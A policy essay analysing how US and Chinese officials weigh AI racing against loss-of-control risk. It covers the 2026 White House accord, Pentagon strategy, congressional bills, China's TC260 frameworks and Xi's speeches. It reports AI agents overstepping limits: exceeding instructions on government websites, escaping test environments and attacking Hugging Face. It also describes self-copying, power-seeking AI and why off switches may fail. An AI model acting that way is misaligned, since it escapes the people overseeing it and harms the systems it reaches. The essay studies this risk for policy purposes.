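On 29 September, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

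The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. The companies agree to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training as well as deployment, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These commitments come closer to meeting the first test than anything in the June order. The phrase about unintended access closely matches the summer's accidents, which probably prompted it, so Washington, like the companies, seems to have acted after an accident.

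The signatories believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". If each company could do that without losing ground to the others, there would be no safety dilemma. They promise to meet and set common standards, which might ease the problem if the standards included enough time for testing. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so a lenient audit at one company would satisfy the accord just as a demanding audit at another would. They accept that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

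### A new name and a new task force

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. He had said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κάνει... rebranding στην AI και δοκιμάζει τον όρο «Υπερνοημοσύνη»*.

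This makes American documents harder to interpret. In a federal document, "superintelligence" may now refer to a chatbot that answers questions about passports, and an official who promises to lead the world in superintelligence may have no opinion on whether machines will ever outthink people. The older statutory definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, also has a gap. It describes AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives", which does not obviously cover a system that pursues objectives nobody gave it. The officials who write the new definition could correct that.

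Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel chief. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

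Trump announced that the force's job is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. He named consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies among the groups it should consult, but he did not name researchers who study whether AI systems obey. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The report will be better evidence than the announcement of whether the government understands the safety dilemma, because the officials who write it will have to choose which risks to name.

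Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. His current job may be more relevant than his career, because he runs the agencies that try to find out what rivals are doing, and any agreement to slow down would depend on that information.

### The armed forces

The Department of War has gone further than the White House in comparing the two sides of the dilemma. In the AI strategy he signed in January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. He described military AI as a race that speed would decide, wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and allowed officials to waive internal rules that stood in the way.

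Hegseth did not define alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was conceding that the armed forces might use systems that do not reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, and judging this the smaller danger. But the word can also mean agreement between departments, and his sentence comes from a passage about how fast the department adopts AI. Even if he meant the technical sense, he was writing about using models that companies had already released, where a faulty system may misidentify a target or leak a plan. Accepting such faults is easier to justify than accepting loss of control, because an army can withdraw bad software.

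The department's older rules are more careful about the use of force. The department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Engineers must test the weapons in realistic conditions and reduce the chance of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

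The two documents can coexist because the directive concerns weapons, while the strategy covers work from paperwork to planning. But the directive exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, the area in which AI agents most conspicuously exceeded their instructions in 2026. It is also department policy, not a statute, so it may be one of the rules officials could waive for speed. Knowing whether they have waived it would be more informative than either document.

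Hegseth's strategy fails the second test because he recommends moving fast without considering whether that makes alignment worse. His chief technology officer, Emil Michael, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which lets him bring the department's view of speed directly into civilian policy.

### What chip controls reveal

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Because the restrictions cost American companies revenue, they are good evidence that officials of both parties believe AI matters for national power. They are much weaker evidence that officials worry about losing control of AI, because a government would restrict chips whether it wanted supremacy or extra time for safety research. Its aim would be clearer from how it used its lead, and neither the Action Plan nor the June order reserves any of that lead for slower,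 safer development.

In December 2025 Trump made an exception to American export controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which was more powerful than the controls had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. A president who expected the first AGI to bring world domination would have strong reasons not to sell a rival the means to build it. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That is a reasonable argument about market share, and it suggests that the "race" in American policy is often a competition for customers and influence rather than for a decisive weapon.

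### The view that the risk is unreal

American officials and legislators take three broad positions on the dilemma. Some say the risk is not real, some say it is real but losing to China would be worse, and others say the race itself is the danger. Trump said repeatedly in September 2026 that the risk is not real.

In an interview broadcast on 3 September, Trump told the British channel GB News that people would always have some small device to stop the machines, according to Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект* (in Bulgarian). A week later, a reporter in Dallas asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Mason (2026), *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He was concerned that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win,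 and he put the American lead over China at about a year.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept more regulation. He said that "we could put guardrails" but that "very negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Later that month he told the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says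 AI Doom Is A Hoax*.

These answers show that Trump has heard the claim, but not that he has examined it. The small device is the closest he comes to giving a reason, since a reliable off switch would prevent loss of control. But OpenAI's agents had already left a closed test environment in July, and an off switch would do little against copies on computers that nobody has identified. He also did not say what evidence would change his mind. Most of the national security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey took the risk more seriously than he does.

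The accord is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because companies would have no need to monitor alignment if the danger were invented. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*, reports that Trump abruptly ended a session with the press around the time of the signing, when a reporter began to challenge him on this point. The public record fits several explanations: Trump may have changed his mind, he may regard hacking by AI agents as a nuisance unrelated to any takeover, or he may have signed a text that others had drafted and that he cared little about.

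Trump's estimate of the lead is hard to reconcile with his refusal to slow down. If the United States is a year ahead and China keeps its present pace, American companies could stop for six months and still be six months ahead. Trump could answer that the risk isn't real, so there is no reason to give up any of the lead, but officials who accept the risk can't give that answer.

### The view that losing to China would be worse

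Vance came close to stating the dilemma in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. This is the fear of exploitation that Jervis described. Vance did not reject restraint on principle, but he did not say what he would do if he were confident that China had stopped.

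Vance is less hesitant in speeches. Abiri quotes his warning at the Paris AI summit three months earlier that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord he praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Politicians can admit doubt in a long interview, but they usually use speeches to present settled policy. The interview may therefore be the better guide to what Vance understands, and the speeches to what he will do.

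Financial Express reports that Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* quotes him calling AI both an opportunity and a threat, but does not specify the threat. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and said that if Congress hurried to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

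This position is coherent, but it depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be and how much racing raises the risk of losing control. An example with invented numbers shows this. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of loss of control and, if control is kept, gives the United States a 90% chance of coming first. For going slowly, the figures are 5% and 50%. If an American victory scores 100 and loss of control scores 0, racing is better for anyone who scores a Chinese victory below about 62. If the risk from racing were 50%, going slowly would be better even for someone who thought a Chinese victory as bad as loss of control.

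Saying that falling behind is the greater danger therefore implies estimates of how likely each disaster is, how bad it would be, and how much racing changes the odds. Vance, Clayton, Johnson and Hegseth gave no such estimates in these statements. They may have better reasons in classified briefings, but in public they treat the harm from losing to China as obvious and leave the harm from racing vague, which makes haste look better than the evidence may warrant.

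The position of David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, does not fit neatly into any of the three. After Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace, he told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks took no position on the risk itself, writing, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

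Sacks has a point, since OpenAI did pause alone that summer. But he treats a slowdown as each company's private choice, whereas the companies complain that a rival may profit from their caution. Liability could ease that problem by making careless rivals pay for the harm they do. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company cannot pay more than it has. His admission about the laboratories is also striking from a presidential adviser. The June order lets the government see finished models if their makers agree, and Sacks was deferring to those makers about everything else.

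### The view that the race itself is the danger

Some members of Congress have come closer to the full argument. At a June 2025 hearing on competition with China, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system and leave the whole world to deal with it. Her question meets most of the third test because it treats an accident by either a rival or the United States as a shared danger. It is evidence only of her own understanding, however, and not of Congress's as a whole.

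Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has approached the subject through oversight of companies. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for government evaluation before release. The bill explicitly covers loss of control, including systems that pursue unintended goals or undermine attempts to shut them down. A year later Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He clearly passes the first test, but concern about one company's conduct doesn't establish concern about the race.

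Two more recent proposals would affect the pace of development to different degrees. Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*, a Romanian report, describes both:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan announced in July 2026, would create rules for deploying advanced models.
- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would suspend development of the most advanced AI until the federal government has set safety standards.

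Trahan complained that safety researchers were resigning and powerful models were escaping from laboratories while companies kept racing. Her complaint connects the race to the accidents, as the second test requires. Sanders and Casar would accept a larger sacrifice than anyone else in Washington, because their suspension would bind American companies whether or not China followed. However, a legislator gives up little by proposing a bill that the president would veto.

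Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest case against the official view. He calls that view the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country should give up safety rules because every month of extra speed is worth more to its security. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation substantially slows innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

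He answers the first argument by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that fast, a country that gives up safeguards to gain one may go without them for much longer than it stays ahead. On the second, he argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and compares AI with cars, where environmental standards encouraged new manufacturers. On the third, he warns that countries would race to be first to press "a button we cannot un-push".

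His evidence about the shrinking gap is strongest against officials who expect AI to keep improving in the ordinary way, and weaker against anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to make a short lead permanent. In that second case, though, Katzke and Futerman's argument about control counts against racing. The comparison with cars is less helpful, because a manufacturer can recall a faulty car.

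Abiri also notes that companies have encouraged the official view. In its March 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Eighteen months later its chief executive wanted the industry to slow down, but Trump was still repeating the older argument. Companies may find it hard to convince officials of the safety dilemma after teaching them to think about winning.

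### What the midterm elections can change

The November 2026 elections decided who sits in Congress from January 2027, but most American policy on the dilemma does not come from Congress. Until his term ends in January 2029, Trump can keep the June order, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force without its approval. He can also veto a bill that imposes licences or a pause, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

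A majority in either chamber has more power to obtain information. It chooses the committee chairs, who can call witnesses and demand documents. The chairs could ask companies what they told the White House about unreleased models, and ask officials why the 90 days in the draft order became 30. The administration could resist by claiming executive privilege, which the companies cannot claim.

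## Chinese strategy documents and statements

Vance and Johnson justify American haste by pointing to what China might do, so their case depends partly on what Chinese leaders want and fear. Chinese officials have described AI escaping human control in more detail than the American strategy documents have. They seldom say that competition makes this more likely, and when they criticise competition, they usually have the United States in mind.

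### Who is speaking, and to whom

A Chinese text carries the authority of whoever issued it. The highest authorities are Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, and the Politburo, the roughly two dozen leaders who run the party. About every six weeks the Politburo holds a study session, at which an outside expert lectures on one subject and Xi gives a speech, as the translator explains in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary. It includes only what the party chose to release, but officials throughout the country take its wording as guidance.

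The Cyberspace Administration of China, which ranks below the leadership, regulates the internet and AI. It guides TC260, a committee that writes technical standards and non-binding advice. Newspapers rank lower still. An editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid run by the Communist Party, may reflect what officials think, but it is not binding on anyone.

Xi's wording quickly reaches lower-ranking documents. In July 2026 he put four questions to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, beginning with how people are to get along with thinking machines. Two months later, TC260 wrote in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that it was looking for the right answers to the four questions, and it reused several of his phrases. The shared wording doesn't show where the ideas began, since leaders' speechwriters also borrow from experts.

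The word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The framework's bilingual title page translates it as "safety" in the title and "security" in the committee's name. Xi's Shanghai speech contains the same ambiguity. In the Chinese wording reported by am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026), he asked for AI to be *anquan* and, a few lines later, objected to countries that stretch the idea of national *anquan*.

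"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. At the Politburo session, Xi called for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning technology that foreigners cannot cut off, and later for the controllability of AI itself. An official who promises safe and controllable AI may therefore mean a model that obeys its operators, a chatbot that avoids forbidden topics, or a supply chain that the United States cannot interrupt. More specific language about systems that copy themselves or seek power shows that the first meaning is intended.

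Texts for foreigners also differ from texts for officials. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concluded that the main readers of TC260's 2025 framework were in China. The committee released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity week, and China took a vaguer proposal to the United Nations a week later. The first framework had also already produced standards for Chinese companies. The committee published an English translation and cited a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which suggests it wanted foreign readers too, but the mainly domestic readership makes the framework harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

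| Text | Main readers | Standing | On control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | Foreign governments and companies | Vice-premier's remarks | AI needs brakes |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Party officials | Leader's guidance | AI should be controllable |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Foreign governments | Diplomatic proposal | Testing and emergency response |
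| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Regulators and developers | Advice | AI may seek resources and power |
| Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Officials | Party instruction | AI is a field of national security |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers | Government policy | "operational loss of control" |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Foreign guests | Leader's speech | AI "always under human control" |
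| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Regulators and developers | Advice | Progress may outrun human control |

The two frameworks contain the most specific warnings but have the least authority. Xi and the Central Committee, whose words officials must follow, have used only general terms.

### What Xi told the Politburo

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its second session devoted to AI, after one in October 2018. According to CSET's translation, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunity. He called for faster lawmaking and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

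One of the six paragraphs in Xinhua's summary of Xi's speech is about risk. Elsewhere he urged the country to "win superiority in the field of AI", master advanced chips and basic software, and train more people. Xi called for both superiority and safety without asking whether pursuing one might damage the other, and he didn't say what he feared might go wrong. The summary therefore passes the first test only on a generous reading of "controllability" and fails the second.

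Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing and Singapore, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the session's themes were familiar but that it showed the leadership paying closer attention to both development and safety. It suggested that DeepSeek's success that winter may have been the reason. Four days after the session, Xi visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai.

An earlier party text comes closer to meeting the second test. In July 2024 the Central Committee decided to set up a system for supervising AI safety. The Economist reported the following month that a study guide on the committee's decisions told officials to give up unchecked growth that sacrifices safety. The guide is stronger evidence because it was written for the people who would have to carry it out. But it treats haste as a fault of industry that the state can correct at home, while the safety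 dilemma is harder to solve because a state cannot restrain other countries' companies.

### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 published its first framework in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that TC260 could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The second version, published a year later, added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the new principle of "preventing loss of control" concerned threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

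These passages clearly pass the first test. They also show that official Chinese texts were describing a fast form of recursive self-improvement, or something close to it, by 2025. Self-awareness is an odd condition to include, since a system could take over computers in pursuit of a goal without being aware of anything.

The second framework's remedies are weaker than its diagnosis. It calls for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, and a system ensuring that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Like Trump's small device, a one-click switch may not stop a system that has already copied itself elsewhere, as happens in TC260's own scenario.

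Loss of control was also one of nearly thirty risks in the document. Sheehan and Singer point out that most of China's binding AI rules have been driven by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and they expect that to continue. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots with the regulator before offering them, which takes time and money. If the regulator delays a chatbot because it might discuss forbidden history, it accepts the delay for the sake of censorship, so the delay is not evidence on either side of the fourth test.

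TC260 released the third version of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface says that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves recursively, and that people should watch closely whether its speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control. The second version had placed this acceleration in the future. The preface attributes the danger to the technology's own momentum and does not mention developers who rush because of one another.

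The third framework deals at length with AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the scheme to personnel management. Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. A human would approve dangerous operations, and an operator retiring an agent would cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. These precautions could have limited the damage from an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they depend on the agent staying where its operator can monitor it.

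Stronger rules may follow. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that in May 2026 three government bodies, including the cyberspace regulator, named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, said would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this in July, so Chinese regulators, like the American companies, were learning from the accident. The regulators were treating a foreign rival's accident as a warning about their own country's systems, which is a step towards the third test.

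TC260 has not settled what should happen when safety and speed conflict. In one sentence of the third framework's principles, it calls innovation and development the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and the goal. A regulator could cite that sentence for or against delaying a model.

According to OhmyNews, TC260 also lists the interruption of supplies by foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI adds a right not to be forced to take sides. Treating supply interruptions as an AI risk implies that a crash programme to make advanced chips in China improves *anquan*, even if it also speeds up the race. An American reader who sees only the English word "safety" could miss this implication.

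### Brakes, a horse and a five-year plan

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, came closer to describing the dilemma than any other Chinese leader. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence without reliable brakes. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could make AI a "grey rhino", a large and visible but neglected danger.

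In the second remark, he links competition to danger and blames no single country, so it nearly passes the second test and part of the third. But he was addressing foreign executives and politicians while Washington was tightening its chip controls, and a warning against disorderly competition could also be a complaint about those controls. The same words in an instruction to Chinese ministries would be much stronger evidence.

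Ding's comparison of safety to brakes also makes the problem look easier than it is. Brakes let a driver go faster, so the comparison implies that safety and speed support each other. In Shanghai, Xi similarly said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Both leaders were applying a standard party formula, that China must pursue development and security together. The two do support each other when a fault would ruin the product, but neither leader said how far China should be willing to fall behind for the sake of safety in a close race. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China hopes to achieve both development and safety, and that it gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

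The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, is mainly a diplomatic text. It calls for timely risk assessment, graded management of AI, more research on making models interpretable, and shared information about threats and emergencies. These measures would all help against loss of control, but the plan doesn't mention that risk, which TC260 had described ten months earlier. Either the diplomats thought the subject too speculative for a document meant to attract developing countries, or they gave it less weight than the technical experts did.

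By July 2026, Xi was raising the theme in his own speeches. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". His concerns included risks inherent in AI as well as abuse and malicious use. He also urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", which fits the security dilemma better than the safety dilemma. He did not connect the two, or suggest that a country might have to develop AI more slowly to keep it under control.

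In October 2025 the Central Committee issued its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Their passages on AI are mostly about using it. Officials are to spread AI through industry, culture, welfare and government, and to take the lead in applying it to industry. The recommendations also call for better laws, rules and ethical codes to govern AI, and list it with nuclear technology, biology, space and the deep sea as fields in which China must strengthen its national security capacity. They do not mention that an AI system might escape its makers' control, or tell officials to slow down if that seemed likely.

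### The security minister and the army

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six dangers in September 2026 in the cyberspace regulator's own magazine. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises them:

- hostile forces using fake videos and AI-written posts to threaten the political system
- cyberattacks, which he thought American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made much easier
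- leaks of secrets, partly through Chinese users of foreign AI products
- the use of export controls and closed models by leading countries to hold others back
- technology that changes faster than the law
- the transformation of warfare.

None of the six items on Chen's list is an AI system that acts against its makers. Chen was writing for Chinese officials about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and less than two weeks after Wang had warned of models escaping their test environments. Bureaucratic interest partly explains why Chen and TC260 differ, since security ministers look for enemies while regulators look for faulty products. TC260's view therefore can't be taken as that of the whole Chinese state. Chen presents AI as a weapon in American hands, and an official who sees it that way has a strong reason to want China to catch up.

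China's armed forces matter because they may use AI where mistakes are hardest to reverse. Most foreign knowledge of their thinking comes from a few scholars who read People's Liberation Army (PLA) journals in Chinese. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, reported in 2017 that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for people to follow. Ryan Fedasiuk, in a 2020 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts worried about strategic stability and unintended escalation. Sam Bresnick, also at CSET, read dozens of articles by Chinese military and defence industry experts for a 2024 study. The experts complained of scarce battlefield data, weak networks and poor testing, and some doubted that commanders could trust the output of AI systems.

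These writers accept that military AI can fail, but they mostly mean that it can misread its surroundings or be fooled by an enemy. Hegseth accepted this lesser danger when he preferred imperfect alignment to delay. The studies can support haste as easily as caution. For example, an officer who writes that the PLA lacks data and reliable networks may be asking for a larger budget. Journal articles present experts' arguments, so they are a poor guide to what commanders have decided.

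In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats listed five defining features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to act in ways beyond human expectations. These two features together are close to loss of control in the strict sense. The definition is so narrow that few real weapons would meet it, which leaves China free to build almost any weapon that can be switched off. In September 2026, according to The Straits Times, China's deputy representative to the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments to be careful with military AI in order to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He linked competition to the danger of war rather than to loss of control.

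### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that a race between the United States and China has begun. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance through superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

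Research on Chinese policy gives them some support. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, one contributor notes that after the release of ChatGPT the government reformed markets and widened access to computing power and data, rather than putting its main resources behind a few leading AGI companies. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies working on civilian applications. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian companies too. Triolo also thinks that officials in Beijing know about the American belief in a decisive strategic advantage but have probably not thought through its implications.

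Other evidence suggests that China is competing to lead in AI. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek aims for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. China's 2017 plan set the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Xi has spoken of winning superiority. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports that the state invests in chips, models and consumer products. In 2024 the state set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry alone.

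Much of this disagreement is about what "race" means. Xi's remarks to the Politburo show that China is competing for leadership in AI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim concerns only a state project to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, so both can be true. Spending on chips does little to show which kind of race China is in, because a country needs chips both to run AI in its factories and to train a superintelligence. A company's ambition is also different from a state's, although a government that lets several companies pursue AGI may end up in the race without having chosen to join it.

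The release of open-weight models is better evidence. Chinese developers let anyone, including American rivals, download the weights of many of their best models. A government that expected the next model to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to allow this. While Chinese companies are behind, commercial motives can also explain the releases, because free models attract users. If Beijing began to forbid such releases as its companies caught up, or to concentrate the country's computing power in one or two laboratories, the case that China is racing to AGI would be much stronger.

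Rendall and colleagues' reservation about what China does in public is important because a secret project would leave few traces in public documents. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold, which would mean that American officials help create the race by describing it as a fact.

### A state that wants AI everywhere

The government's main programme, AI Plus, aims to bring AI into factories, farms, hospitals, schools and public offices. *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (The Nation, Thailand, 2026) cites a report that more than 80% of China's major industries had adopted AI, though adoption can mean anything from using one chatbot to fully automating a plant. A country with this aim can benefit from existing models, so it might seem to be outside the safety dilemma.

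A change to the worked example from the formal models shows why China may race even if it wants only prosperity, not dominance. In that example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if one state raced and 40% if both did, and a safe loss was worth 30. Suppose the United States still values a safe win at 100, so it races whatever China does. China values a safe win at 60, the same as a safe outcome in which neither side races. If China races, it can expect 27 (a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe times 45, the average of winning and losing). If it doesn't race, it can expect 24 (an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe times 30). China therefore does slightly better by racing.

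The result reverses if coming second is less bad for China. If a safe loss is worth 40 to China, standing aside yields 32 and racing yields 30. Standing aside is the better choice whenever a safe loss is worth more than 36. A state that wants AI to be widely used can therefore hold back as long as it expects to buy, copy or build good enough AI from behind. American chip controls weaken that expectation, while cheap open models strengthen it, as would a believable promise that the winner would share. Triolo describes a more violent possibility, in which Beijing acts against Taiwan because it believes American companies are close to AGI with chips made there.

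Wide use also carries its own risk, because a model that runs in millions of phones and offices has more chances to do harm than one that stays in a laboratory. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its industry has put far more money into agents. The column expects Chinese agents to misbehave before long. According to The Straits Times, one already had in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government test environment. For a government pursuing AI Plus, slowing down would delay growth across the whole economy, even if no other country had AI. But an accident in an American laboratory could still harm China, so China has a strong interest in American caution.

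### Reactions to the American call for a slowdown

When American company leaders called for caution in September 2026, Chinese state media attacked them. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the Global Times described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" designed to keep China out of advanced AI. The next day, an editorial in China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, called the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes both editorials and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who warned the same day against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

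TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI that same Monday. The committee had prepared it long before and was not responding to Amodei. Still, Chinese officials were telling their own developers to watch for a danger while a government spokesman was accusing people of fearmongering. The most likely explanation is that they objected to who was asking for restraint and on what terms.

Guo was milder on Tuesday. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could find a solution alone. He cited the speed of progress as a reason for more safeguards, but did not agree that anyone should slow down.

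The suspicion has a basis in Amodei's text, since he wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could fully accept the danger and still reject that offer, just as an American official would reject a slowdown that locked in a Chinese lead. China Daily's complaint that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" is also fair, although Amodei's third step included coordination with authoritarian governments.

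But Beijing's suspicion would be more convincing if it came with a counter-offer, such as a ceiling on capabilities, which favours whoever is behind. In these replies, the ministry and the newspapers asked for a larger role for the United Nations and for China to be included. The Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. It may be right, since two isolated groups of researchers would repeat each other's mistakes. But the newspaper used the point only against the United States and did not consider whether Chinese haste adds to the same risk.

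Some people in the Chinese industry doubt the alarm for a different reason. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating. According to the Korea Times, he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Liang Wenfeng seems less sure that the risks are far away. He co-wrote a recent DeepSeek paper that calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy".

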